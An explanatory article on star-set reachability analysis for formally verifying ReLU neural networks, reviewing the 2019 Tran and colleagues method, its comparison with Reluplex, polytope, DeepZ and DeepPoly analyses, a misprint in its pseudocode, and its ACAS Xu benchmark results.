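# Star-set reachability analysis of deep neural networks (Tran, Johnson and colleagues, 2019)

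## The problem of verifying a neural network, and the methods available before 2019

Star-set reachability analysis computes every output that a neural network can give when its input may lie anywhere in a chosen region. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced it in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the Formal Methods congress in Porto in October 2019. They claimed that one version of their algorithm computes the set of outputs exactly, and does so faster on many processor cores than the two exact methods they compared it with. A second version computes a somewhat larger set in less time, and they claimed that this set is still tight enough to prove properties that other approximate methods could not.

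### Safety as a question about sets

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The methods here are for networks whose activation function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one by zero. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b the rule is

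y = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(x) = max(0, x) for each coordinate.

Training fixes the weights and biases. Verification begins after that, with a finished network.

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and two outputs. For the input (1, 1), the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 2.5, −1 and 1.5. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output layer then gives (0, 3). If each input can instead take any value between 0 and 2, there are infinitely many possible inputs, and the set of all their outputs is the reachable set. The first output never exceeds 0.5 anywhere in this set.

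In general, the input set I is a polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities, and the reachable set R is the set of outputs F(x) for all x in I, where F is the network. The safety requirement S is a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. The network is safe on I if and only if R ∩ ¬S = ∅, meaning that no reachable output is unsafe. Any point in that intersection comes from at least one input that violates the requirement, called a counterexample.

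Suppose the small network's first output is required to stay at or below 1. An exact analysis computes R itself and finds the network safe. A faster analysis might keep only the lowest and highest value of each neuron and discard how the neurons vary together. On this network, it gives an upper limit of 2.5 for the first output. That limit is correct, but it doesn't show whether the output can exceed 1, so the answer is "unknown". Both analyses are sound, meaning that they never report an unsafe network as safe. Only the exact one is complete, meaning that it always determines whether the property holds if given enough time. An analysis that computes a larger set containing R is called over-approximate. It is faster than an exact analysis but may return "unknown".

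Running a network on sample inputs cannot verify it, because the samples are finite and a violation may lie between them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, note that earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they judge even this insufficient to rule out faults in a continuous network. A search that follows the network's gradients towards bad outputs works better than blind sampling, but it can also miss violations. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, ran a leading attack of this kind on 40 cases that all contained violations. It found a violation in 24 of them when started from 50 random inputs, and in only 6 when started from 10.

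Certainty is expensive, though. Katz and colleagues argued that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, by running the network on it, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling one out takes exponentially long in the worst case. Their argument translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false terms by "or", and the task is to find values that make every clause true. The network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause one ReLU computes

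1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output neuron adds up the clauses. It reaches n, the number of clauses, only if all of them are true, so a tool that could always decide quickly whether the output can equal n would also solve the puzzle quickly.

The published proof has gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction has to force them close to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a component that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 0.5 both terms are zero, so values in the middle of the range also pass. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in both halves of the proof and confirmed the result. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and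 a single output. At best, therefore, an exact method will stay well away from the worst case on the networks that people actually use.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test for these methods is a family of 45 small networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system takes sensor measurements and advises the aircraft whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The 45 networks together take up less than 3 MB.

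Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it appears, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The full problem has two more variables, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine chosen values). The designers trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in all. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, not the highest. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

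Katz and colleagues wrote down ten requirements for these networks. Properties 1 to 4 apply to many networks at once:

- **Property 1.** If the intruder is distant (more than about 55,900 feet away) and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.
- **Property 2.** In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, so it is never the worst option. This applies to the 36 networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict".
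- **Property 3.** If the intruder is directly ahead, 1500 to 1800 feet away, and flying towards the drone, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. The network must not advise carrying on.
- **Property 4.** The same holds if the intruder is directly ahead at that distance and flying away, but more slowly than the drone.

Properties 3 and 4 apply to 42 networks. Properties 5 to 10 each cover one network and a particular region of inputs. Property 5, for instance, requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

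### Reluplex

Without its ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, could routinely check whether any input breaks a linear requirement. The obvious way to handle a ReLU is to split it into two linear cases, one where its input is positive and the neuron passes it on, and one where the input is negative and the neuron gives zero. But 300 neurons make up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and general-purpose solvers that work through the cases soon get stuck. Katz and colleagues gave five of these solvers eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with four hours for each query. Two solvers answered none, two answered two each, and one answered three.

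The Reluplex solver delays splitting the problem into cases for as long as it can. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first does not require the pair to satisfy the ReLU function. It then searches for a network input that violates the property, starting from an assignment of values that may break some of the conditions and correcting it step by step. It first corrects variables outside their permitted range. It then takes a ReLU pair whose values do not match and changes one to fit the other, which may push another variable out of range and require another correction.

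The Reluplex paper illustrates this with a toy network. One input x feeds two hidden neurons, which receive x and −x, and the output is the sum of their outgoing values. The solver must determine whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero. The output is then too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, which also raises the first neuron's outgoing value to 0.5. That neuron's incoming value is still 0, which violates the ReLU function, so the solver raises it to 0.5 as well. This forces x to 0.5 and the second neuron's incoming value to −0.5, for which an outgoing value of 0 is correct. Every condition now holds, so the solver has found a suitable input without considering separate cases for each neuron being active or inactive.

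When a pair keeps breaking, Reluplex repairs it five times and then splits, treating the positive and negative cases separately and backtracking from any case that leads to a contradiction. The splits guarantee that the search ends. They also tighten the bounds on other variables, which often shows that another neuron's input cannot change sign, so that neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Each of the eight simple queries took Reluplex between 2 and 93 seconds.

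The four properties that cover many networks were harder:

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Total time on solved networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | about 110 hours |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | about 23 hours |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | about 8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | about 3.5 hours |

Property 1 alone took more than 1.5 million splits. Katz and colleagues attribute the many violations of property 2 to the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. Property 8 requires one network either to keep advising "weak left" or to report "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where it did neither, a more useful failure because it confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations.

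The figure of 35 should be 33, because Wang and colleagues found that two of the networks do not violate property 2 and that the supposed counterexamples came from rounding errors. Reluplex calculates with rounded decimal numbers because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. The two networks' counterexamples were false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed violations, but they show that a proof about an algorithm does not automatically apply to the program that runs it.

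### The polytope method

For each query, Reluplex returns a verdict and at most one counterexample. It does not describe how the network behaves across the whole input region, and checking a new requirement on the same inputs requires a new run. Computing the reachable set avoids both limitations, and members of the Vanderbilt group had been working on this approach since 2017.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, proved that if the input set is a union of polytopes, the output set is also a union of polytopes. Their algorithm maps each polytope through a layer's weights and biases, then goes through every pattern of positive and negative signs across the layer's neurons. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ patterns, though in practice many yield empty sets. For a random network with seven hidden layers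 of seven neurons, the algorithm computed a reachable set of 1,250 polytopes in 1,238 seconds on a laptop, or 705 seconds with four cores in parallel. That network had only 49 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

The version by Tran, Musau and colleagues processes a layer one neuron at a time. If the neuron's input can be either positive or negative on the current polytope, the algorithm splits the polytope at zero, keeps the positive part unchanged and sets that coordinate to zero in the negative part. To avoid needless splits, it first finds the range of each neuron's input by solving linear programmes (LPs), which minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. It skips any neuron whose input cannot be negative. The resulting polytopes do not depend on one another, so different cores can process them at the same time.

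This was enough to handle real ACAS Xu networks. On a four-core computer, Tran, Musau and colleagues verified property 3 on three networks and property 4 on three. The fastest case took 249 seconds and produced 16 polytopes, while the slowest took 4,638 seconds and produced 345. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes these benchmarks as easy, and six cases are weak evidence about the remaining networks and properties. Tran, Musau and colleagues also found that the last two layers usually took more than half of the time, because by then there are many polytopes, each defined by a long list of inequalities.

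Much of the computation comes from how the method represents a polytope. A list of inequalities Ax ≤ b makes it easy to test whether a point belongs to the set, and a cut just adds one more inequality. Applying a map y = Wx is harder, because the algorithm has to turn inequalities in x into inequalities in y. If W has an inverse, it can substitute W⁻¹y for x. But a matrix that maps 50 neurons to 5 outputs has no inverse, and neither does the step that sets a coordinate to zero, so the algorithm has to eliminate variables. A textbook way to eliminate one variable is to combine every inequality that bounds it from above with every one that bounds it from below. Ten of each kind can become a hundred, and the next elimination starts from the longer list. Storing the corners of the polytope instead makes the map easy, since each corner can be mapped separately, but a box in 50 dimensions has 2⁵⁰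 corners, or about 10¹⁵.

According to Tran and colleagues, star sets avoid the heavy computation that this mapping step requires. The idea came from the verification of physical systems that follow linear differential equations. In *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016) described a set by a centre, a few direction vectors and a condition on how far one may move along each. This let them carry a set in n dimensions forward in time with only n + 1 simulations. In *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, Bak and Duggirala (2017) used linear inequalities for the condition, allowed more direction vectors than dimensions, and analysed a system with more than 10,000 dimensions. The 2019 paper applies their definition to neural networks.

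## How the method works, and what is proved about it

### Star sets

A polytope's inequalities test proposed points, whereas a star set, or star, is a formula that produces them. Tran and colleagues define it by a centre c, a list of basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a predicate, which is a list of linear constraints Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α = (α₁, …, αₘ). With the basis vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the star contains the points

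x = c + Vα = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for every α such that Cα ≤ d.

Any polytope can be written as a star with zero as the centre, the unit vectors as the basis and the polytope's inequalities as the predicate, so α initially equals x.

A small network will serve as an example throughout. It has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

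The input star has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and four constraints, which keep α₁ and α₂ between −1 and 1.

Two operations do most of the work. One is the affine map that a layer's weights W and biases b apply to a set. Substituting the formula for x gives

W(c + Vα) + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α.

The result is a star with a new centre and new basis vectors but the same predicate. In the example, the weights turn the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1). The square of inputs becomes a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), but the four constraints on α are the same. W doesn't need an inverse, and there are no variables to eliminate, which was the step that took the most computation in the polytope method. For an ACAS Xu network the star has five basis vectors, one per input, so passing it through the weights of a typical hidden layer means multiplying a 50 × 50 matrix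 by a 50 × 5 one.

The other operation intersects the star with a half-space Hx ≤ g. Substituting x = c + Vα turns this into a constraint on the coefficients, (HV)α ≤ g − Hc, which is added to the predicate. The centre and basis do not change.

Checking whether a given point belongs to a star is harder than with some other set representations, because it requires solving an LP to find coefficients that produce the point. Reachability analysis rarely requires this check. It usually involves checking whether a star is empty or finding a coordinate's minimum and maximum, which are also done by solving LPs over α.

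### The exact algorithm

The exact algorithm follows the same steps as the polytope method, with stars in place of polytopes. In each layer it applies the weights and biases to every star, finds the range of each neuron's input, and splits the star wherever that input can have either sign. The input to neuron i is cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of V, so one LP finds its minimum and another finds its maximum. In the negative half of a split, or when the input is never positive, the algorithm sets the neuron's coordinate to zero by clearing entry i of c and row i of V. Separate processor cores can again work on different stars.

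The pseudocode computes the ranges only once per layer, before any splitting. After a split on one neuron, the ranges of other neurons may be out of date, so a later split can produce an empty star. Empty stars don't make the answer wrong, but a program has to discard them to limit the number of stars.

In the example, each hidden neuron's input ranges from −2 to 2, so both neurons need a split. This produces four stars. (The table includes zero in both halves of each split, which is harmless because ReLU gives zero there either way.)

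| x₁ + x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | Output y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2α₁ | 0 to 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | α₁ + α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | α₁ − α₂ | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reachable set is the union of the four sets, the interval [0, 2]. This proves both requirements that the approximate methods are tested on below, y ≤ 2.5 and y ≥ −0.5.

### How large the computation can get

Each neuron turns a star into at most two, so a network of N neurons yields at most 2ᴺ stars. Each split adds one constraint to each half, so a star that began with p constraints ends with at most N + p. The number of coefficients, m, never changes. Tran and colleagues conclude that verification requires, in the worst case, checking whether each of 2ᴺ linear programs has a solution. Each program has m variables and N + p + s constraints, where s is the number of inequalities in the safety requirement.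 This constraint count is correct when the unsafe region is defined by s inequalities that must all hold. If the safety requirement itself has several inequalities, breaking any one of them is unsafe, so each needs its own check.

For an ACAS Xu network whose input region is a box, every LP has five variables and at most 310 constraints before those for the unsafe region are added. Each LP is easy to solve, but there might be 2³⁰⁰ of them, as one would expect of an exact method for an NP-complete problem.

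Tran and colleagues remark that the actual number of stars is usually much smaller than the worst case, but do not explain why. Part of the reason is geometric. In the first layer, each neuron's input changes sign across one flat boundary in the space of network inputs. Fifty such boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible sign patterns. A small input region also meets fewer of the boundaries. The limit on the number of pieces helps only when the network has few inputs. Once a layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, as can easily happen with images, every pattern of signs is geometrically possible.

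### Recovering every violating input

When a property fails, the exact algorithm can return the complete set of inputs that violate it, because each α identifies the same input throughout the network. That input is c + Vα. The affine maps change the centre and basis but not α, and the splits only restrict which values of α remain. So if a final star has centre cᵢ, basis Vᵢ and predicate Pᵢ, the network maps the input c + Vα to the output cᵢ + Vᵢα for every α that satisfies Pᵢ.

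To find violations, the algorithm intersects each final star with the unsafe region, which adds constraints on α to the star's predicate. If none of the resulting predicates has a solution, the network is safe. Otherwise, the algorithm combines each predicate that has a solution with the centre and basis of the input star, and the union of these new stars is the full set of counterexample inputs. A polytope that stores only inequalities on the outputs can't be used this way, because it doesn't record which inputs led to those outputs. Tran and colleagues prove both the safety check and the completeness of the counterexample set.

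Suppose the example network must satisfy y ≤ 1.5. The table of four stars gives the violations directly:

- If both sums are non-negative, y = 2α₁, so the violating inputs have x₁ > 0.75 and x₂ between −x₁ and x₁.
- If only x₁ + x₂ is positive, the violating inputs have x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. They form a triangle with corners (0.75, 0.75), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1).
- If only x₁ − x₂ is positive, they form the mirror image of that triangle, at the bottom of the square.
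- If neither sum is positive, y = 0 and there is no violation.

Together, these pieces form a strip along the right edge of the input square. The strip is 0.25 wide in the middle and widens to 0.5 at the top and bottom, and it covers about 14% of the square. It isn't convex, so no single polytope could describe it.

### The over-approximate algorithm

The second algorithm avoids splitting altogether. Take a neuron whose input x ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, and call its output y. The algorithm introduces a new coefficient αₘ₊₁ to stand for y and adds three constraints:

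y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The third constraint requires y to lie on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of ReLU between l and u consists of the triangle's two lower edges, so the enlarged set contains every actual output and the method is sound. To finish the step, the algorithm clears the neuron's old entry in c and row in V, and adds a basis vector with a 1 in the neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. The neuron's coordinate is now αₘ₊₁. The old coefficients remain in the predicate, where they still tie the neuron to the inputs and to the other neurons.

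Neurons whose sign is already known need no new coefficient, and the algorithm treats them as the exact algorithm does. Every layer therefore produces a single star. In the worst case, its predicate grows to N + m variables and 3N + p constraints, or 305 and 910 for an ACAS Xu network with a box of inputs. The LPs grow larger with each layer, but their number grows only with the number of neurons.

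In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The new coefficient α₃ stands for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and must satisfy

α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ + α₂, α₃ ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/2 + 1.

The constraints on α₄, for the other neuron, are the same with α₁ − α₂ in place of α₁ + α₂. The output y is α₃ + α₄. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ α₁ + 2, which is at most 3, and the lower limits give y ≥ 0. The approximate star therefore gives the range [0, 3]. This proves y ≥ −0.5, but the method returns "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5.

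Ehlers (2017) had already given the triangle's three inequalities in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, which the 2019 paper does not cite. Ehlers put the constraints for all neurons into one LP and used it to prune a search over which neurons are active. Ehlers first computed the bounds l and u by simple interval arithmetic, then tightened them by solving further LPs that included the property under test, and could repeat this step with the better bounds. The approximate star leaves the property out, so one can compute it once and check several properties against it. If both methods use the same l and u, they describe the same set of outputs. Tran and colleagues added a way to carry the triangles through the network as a star, in the same form as the exact analysis.

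### A misprint in the third constraint

Anyone who implements the approximate algorithm from the paper's pseudocode will run into an error. The program has to write the third constraint in terms of the coefficients. Substituting x = cᵢ + Vᵢα into αₘ₊₁ ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) and moving the terms that contain α to the left gives

αₘ₊₁ − (u/(u − l))Vᵢα ≤ u(cᵢ − l)/(u − l).

The pseudocode instead has ul(1 − cᵢ)/(u − l) on the right-hand side, in both the conference paper and the preprint that contains the proofs. The correct constant can also be written as −ul(1 − cᵢ/l)/(u − l), so the printed version seems to be missing a minus sign and the division of cᵢ by l.

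With cᵢ = 0, l = −1 and u = 1, the correct constant is 1/2 and the printed one is −1/2. The printed constraint is then y ≤ x/2 − 1/2. For any x below 1, this makes y negative, which contradicts y ≥ 0. At x = 1, it requires y ≤ 0, while another constraint requires y ≥ 1. The star is therefore empty, and because an empty set never touches the unsafe region, the verifier would pass every network as safe.

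The software used in the experiments probably had the correct formula, since it plotted non-empty approximate sets and returned "unknown" for some networks. The inequality in the paper's main text is also correct. Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) restate the algorithm with the correct inequality in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, and their description is a safer starting point for an implementation.

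### Other ways to enclose a ReLU

Tran and colleagues compare their triangle with the shapes in two verifiers by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, DeepZ (2018) and DeepPoly (2019). DeepZ works with zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients each range freely over an interval. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a star can represent any zonotope but, unlike a zonotope, does not have to be symmetric. A triangle isn't symmetric about any centre, so DeepZ has to enclose the ReLU in a parallelogram:

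ux/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper edge is the same as the triangle's. The lower edge runs parallel to it through the origin, so y can be negative, although a ReLU's output never is. The parallelogram has exactly twice the area of the triangle, but zonotopes make the ranges very quick to compute. When every coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, coordinate i can differ from its value at the centre by at most the sum of the absolute values in row i of V, so there is no LP to solve. Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks*, later used this shortcut for stars.

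DeepPoly gives each neuron only one lower and one upper bound, to stop the constraints from multiplying. The upper bound is again the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x.

For the example network, the four analyses give these results:

| Analysis | Treatment of an undecided neuron | Range of y | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≥ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | split | [0, 2] | proved | proved |
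| Approximate star | triangle, three constraints | [0, 3] | unknown | proved |
| DeepPoly, with y ≥ 0 | two constraints | [0, 3] | unknown | proved |
| Zonotope | parallelogram | [−1, 3] | unknown | unknown |

Plain interval arithmetic, which keeps only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, gives [0, 4] for y here. This proves that y ≥ −0.5, which the zonotope cannot prove, so the more elaborate shape is not always better.

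The network is so simple that DeepPoly and the approximate star give the same result, but the star's extra constraint does narrow the possible outputs of a hidden neuron for a given input. At the input (1, 1), the first hidden neuron receives 2, the top of its range. The star's three constraints then allow only 2 as its output, while DeepPoly's two allow anything from 0 to 2. In a deeper network, this imprecision would carry over into later layers.

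Antal and colleagues call the triangle the tightest possible relaxation of ReLU. That is true if l and u are all one knows about the neuron's input, and the example shows how much precision can be lost by using only these bounds. When x₁ = 1, neither x₁ + x₂ nor x₁ − x₂ can be negative, so both neurons pass their inputs on unchanged and the output is exactly 2. But the triangles depend only on each neuron's overall range of −2 to 2. At the input (1, 0), where each neuron receives 1, they allow each to output 1.5, which produces the false maximum of 3. Relaxations that treat several neurons together can be tighter, but Antal and colleagues note that they often need exponentially many constraints.

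For the same reason, a point in the approximate star may not be a real output, and Antal and colleagues describe the approximate algorithm as unsuited to creating counterexamples. An LP search for an output above 2.5 can return the input (1, 0) with a supposed output of 3, but the network outputs 2. It can still be worth running the network on such an input. Under the stricter requirement y ≤ 1.5, running it on (1, 0) confirms a violation, since 2 exceeds 1.5.

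## The 2019 experiments on ACAS Xu and on digit recognition

Tran and colleagues tested both algorithms on two tasks. In the first, they proved safety requirements for ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. In the second, they measured how much noise digit-recognition networks, which have 784 inputs, can tolerate. The exact algorithm worked on the ACAS Xu networks but mostly failed on the digit-recognition networks.

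### The design of the ACAS Xu test

The test consists of 17 pairs of a network and a property, and the property holds in every pair. Tran and colleagues rented an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores and 384 GB of memory. The exact star method and the polytope method they had published earlier that year each ran on 90 cores. The over-approximate methods ran on one core, as did Reluplex, which cannot use more. The time limit per pair was one hour for the polytope method and 24 hours for Reluplex, whose slowest pair took 100 minutes.

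The paper's property labels don't all match the Reluplex numbering. Its φ1 is property 1, but Tran and colleagues note in an appendix to the extended version that φ2 is property 3 and φ3 is property 4. So the test covers property 1 on one network, property 3 on five and property 4 on eleven, and leaves out property 2. Anyone who takes φ2 for property 2 will think the results contradict those of Katz and colleagues, who found that most networks violate property 2.

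Using only safe pairs also affects the comparison of running times, because Reluplex stops at the first violation it finds, whereas the exact star method computes the whole reachable set before it checks anything. On a safe pair Reluplex has to complete its search, so the star method's disadvantage is smallest there. Properties 1, 3 and 4 cover 129 pairs in total, and Tran and colleagues do not explain how they chose their 17.

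### Exact analysis against Reluplex

| Property | Pairs | Reluplex, total time | Exact star, total time | Ratio of totals | Pairs polytopes finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5,986 s | 1,481 s | 4.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5,020 s | 219 s | 23 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 4,188 s | 270 s | 15.5 | 10 |
| All | 17 | 15,194 s | 1,970 s | 7.7 | 10 |

Tran and colleagues report that the exact star method was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex. That figure is the mean of 17 ratios, which range from 4 to 62, so a pair that took Reluplex 42 seconds counts as much as the one that took 100 minutes. The ratio of the total times is about 7.7.

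One pair, property 1 on network 1-1, accounts for the gap between the two figures. It took the star method 1,481 seconds, three quarters of its total. Without that pair, the ratio of total times is 18.8, so "about 19 times" is a fair description of the other 16. On that pair, the star method's advantage was only a factor of 4. It was also the slowest pair in the test for both methods, and the only one whose input region leaves both angles free. One case can't establish a trend, but it is a reason not to expect a 19-fold gain on harder problems.

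Either figure compares 90 cores with one. For property 4 on network 2-8, Tran and colleagues also varied the number of cores:

| Method | Cores | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 653 s |
| Exact star | 1 | 790 s |
| Exact star | 10 | 80 s |
| Exact star | 90 | 31 s |

On equal hardware, the star method was about 20% slower than Reluplex on this pair, so its whole advantage came from the extra cores. But it scaled almost perfectly, running 9.8 times faster on ten cores than on one, and Reluplex has no comparable way to divide its search.

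Using 90 cores gave only about a 25-fold speedup. This is probably partly because the algorithm in the pseudocode assigns stars to the cores one layer at a time. The first layer starts from a single star, so it uses one core, and every later layer finishes only when its slowest star has been processed. If the other 16 pairs sped up about as much as this one, Reluplex would have been faster than the star method on most of them with a single core, but this extrapolates from one measured pair.

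When there are many pairs to check, Reluplex can also easily use many cores by running the pairs in parallel. Seventeen copies on 17 cores would take 5,986 seconds, the time of the slowest copy, if they did not slow one another down. The star method took 1,970 seconds to check the same pairs one after another, so by this measure it was about three times faster, with five times the cores. The star method's parallelism is most useful to someone waiting for the answer to one hard query.

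Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can also spread a single query over many cores. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* describes a mode that splits the input region and can process the pieces in parallel. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested a later version of the star method that solves fewer LPs, and gave every tool four cores. It was 21 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25 times faster on property 4, and the four cores can explain at most a factor of four in each speedup.

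By 2019, Reluplex was no longer the fastest exact method. According to the same review, ReluVal, the 2018 tool by Wang and colleagues, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu networks, and its successor Neurify was 5,000 times faster. Tran and colleagues cite the papers behind both tools but did not run either. The averages come from other machines and other selections of properties, so they can't directly rank the star method against these tools. But the gaps are so large that the exact star method is unlikely to have been the fastest available in 2019.

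### Exact analysis against polytopes

The comparison with polytopes is cleaner, because both methods ran on 90 cores of the same machine and differ mainly in how they store the sets. The polytope method timed out on 7 of the 17 pairs, and Tran and colleagues report that the star method was more than 70 times faster on average.

They calculated that average by counting six of the timeouts as if the polytope method had finished in one hour, which understates the advantage of stars, and by leaving out the seventh, property 1. On the ten pairs that both methods finished, stars were between 36 and 80 times faster, with a mean of about 50, and the ratio of total times is also about 50. So this result, unlike the one for Reluplex, does not depend on how the speedups are averaged, and it is good evidence for the claim that stars avoid the polytope method's slowest step.

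### What the over-approximate methods could prove

Tran and colleagues compared their approximate star method with two other over-approximate methods, a zonotope analysis modelled on DeepZ and an analysis modelled on DeepPoly. All 17 pairs are safe, so every "unknown" result means that the method failed to prove that a safe pair was safe.

| Method | Property 1 (1 pair) | Property 3 (5 pairs) | Property 4 (11 pairs) | Proved in all | Time per pair |
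|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 s |
| DeepPoly-style | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 s |
| Approximate star | 1 | 2 | 11 | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 s |

The approximate star proved every pair that either competing method proved, and eight that neither could. This is the paper's strongest practical result. Over six layers, the extra constraint that turns DeepPoly's two-sided bound into a full triangle raised the number of pairs proved from 6 to 14 in almost the same time, though it looks minor for one neuron.

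Property 1 is an exception. The exact star method took 25 minutes on 90 cores, while the zonotope method proved the property in 0.07 seconds on one core. Even the zonotope's loose overestimate of the reachable set stays below the limit of 1500, so the network must satisfy this property by a wide margin. That margin doesn't make the exact method faster, because it still has to compute every piece of the reachable set.

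On average, the approximate star was 118 times faster than Reluplex. Both used one core, so hardware does not inflate this figure. However, the average includes three pairs that Reluplex proved but for which the star returned "unknown". It also includes an error in the table, which gives a ratio of 79.7 for property 4 on network 2-3. That is the ratio for the Reluplex time in the row above; the correct value is 51.8. With that corrected, the mean over the 14 pairs that the star proved is just over 100. Reluplex took 11,981 seconds in total on those pairs and the star took 91, a ratio of 132. These results support the claim of a roughly hundredfold gain for the pairs that the method can settle.

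The same kind of average overstates the performance of the zonotope method far more. Tran and colleagues report it as 12,734 times faster than Reluplex, although it produced no answer on 12 of the 17 pairs.

A user would probably want to combine the two star algorithms, running the approximate one first and the exact one only where the answer is "unknown". Tran and colleagues did not test this, but their timings suggest it would settle all 17 pairs in about four minutes, compared with 33 minutes for the exact method alone. The approximate runs take 109 seconds for all the pairs, and the exact runs on the three left unknown take 131 seconds on 90 cores. Most of the saving comes from not analysing property 1 exactly.

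The timings for DeepZ and DeepPoly need more caution because Tran and colleagues re-implemented both methods in NNV. They did this to plot the sets, which ERAN, the original tool for both methods, did not allow. For property 4 on network 3-8, the plots show the DeepZ and DeepPoly sets spreading well beyond the exact one, while the star set stays close enough for a proof. But the NNV version of DeepPoly finds the range of each neuron by solving LPs, as the star method does. The original DeepPoly, as *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* explains, rewrites each neuron's bounds in terms of earlier layers until only the network's inputs remain, which takes no LP solver. The five or six seconds per pair therefore don't show how fast the original is.

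The number of proofs is a safer comparison than the times because it depends mostly on the shapes that enclose each ReLU. But the 2019 paper shows only one of DeepPoly's two possible lower bounds, y ≥ 0, as an example, and a version that chose between them differently could prove a different number of pairs. DeepZ and DeepPoly also allow for rounding errors, while Tran and colleagues describe no such safeguard for stars.

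### A complete set of violations

The 17 safe pairs had no violations to collect, so Tran and colleagues invented a requirement that network 2-8 violates. For inputs in the region of property 4, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 15.8 whenever the score for "strong right" is at or below 15.09.

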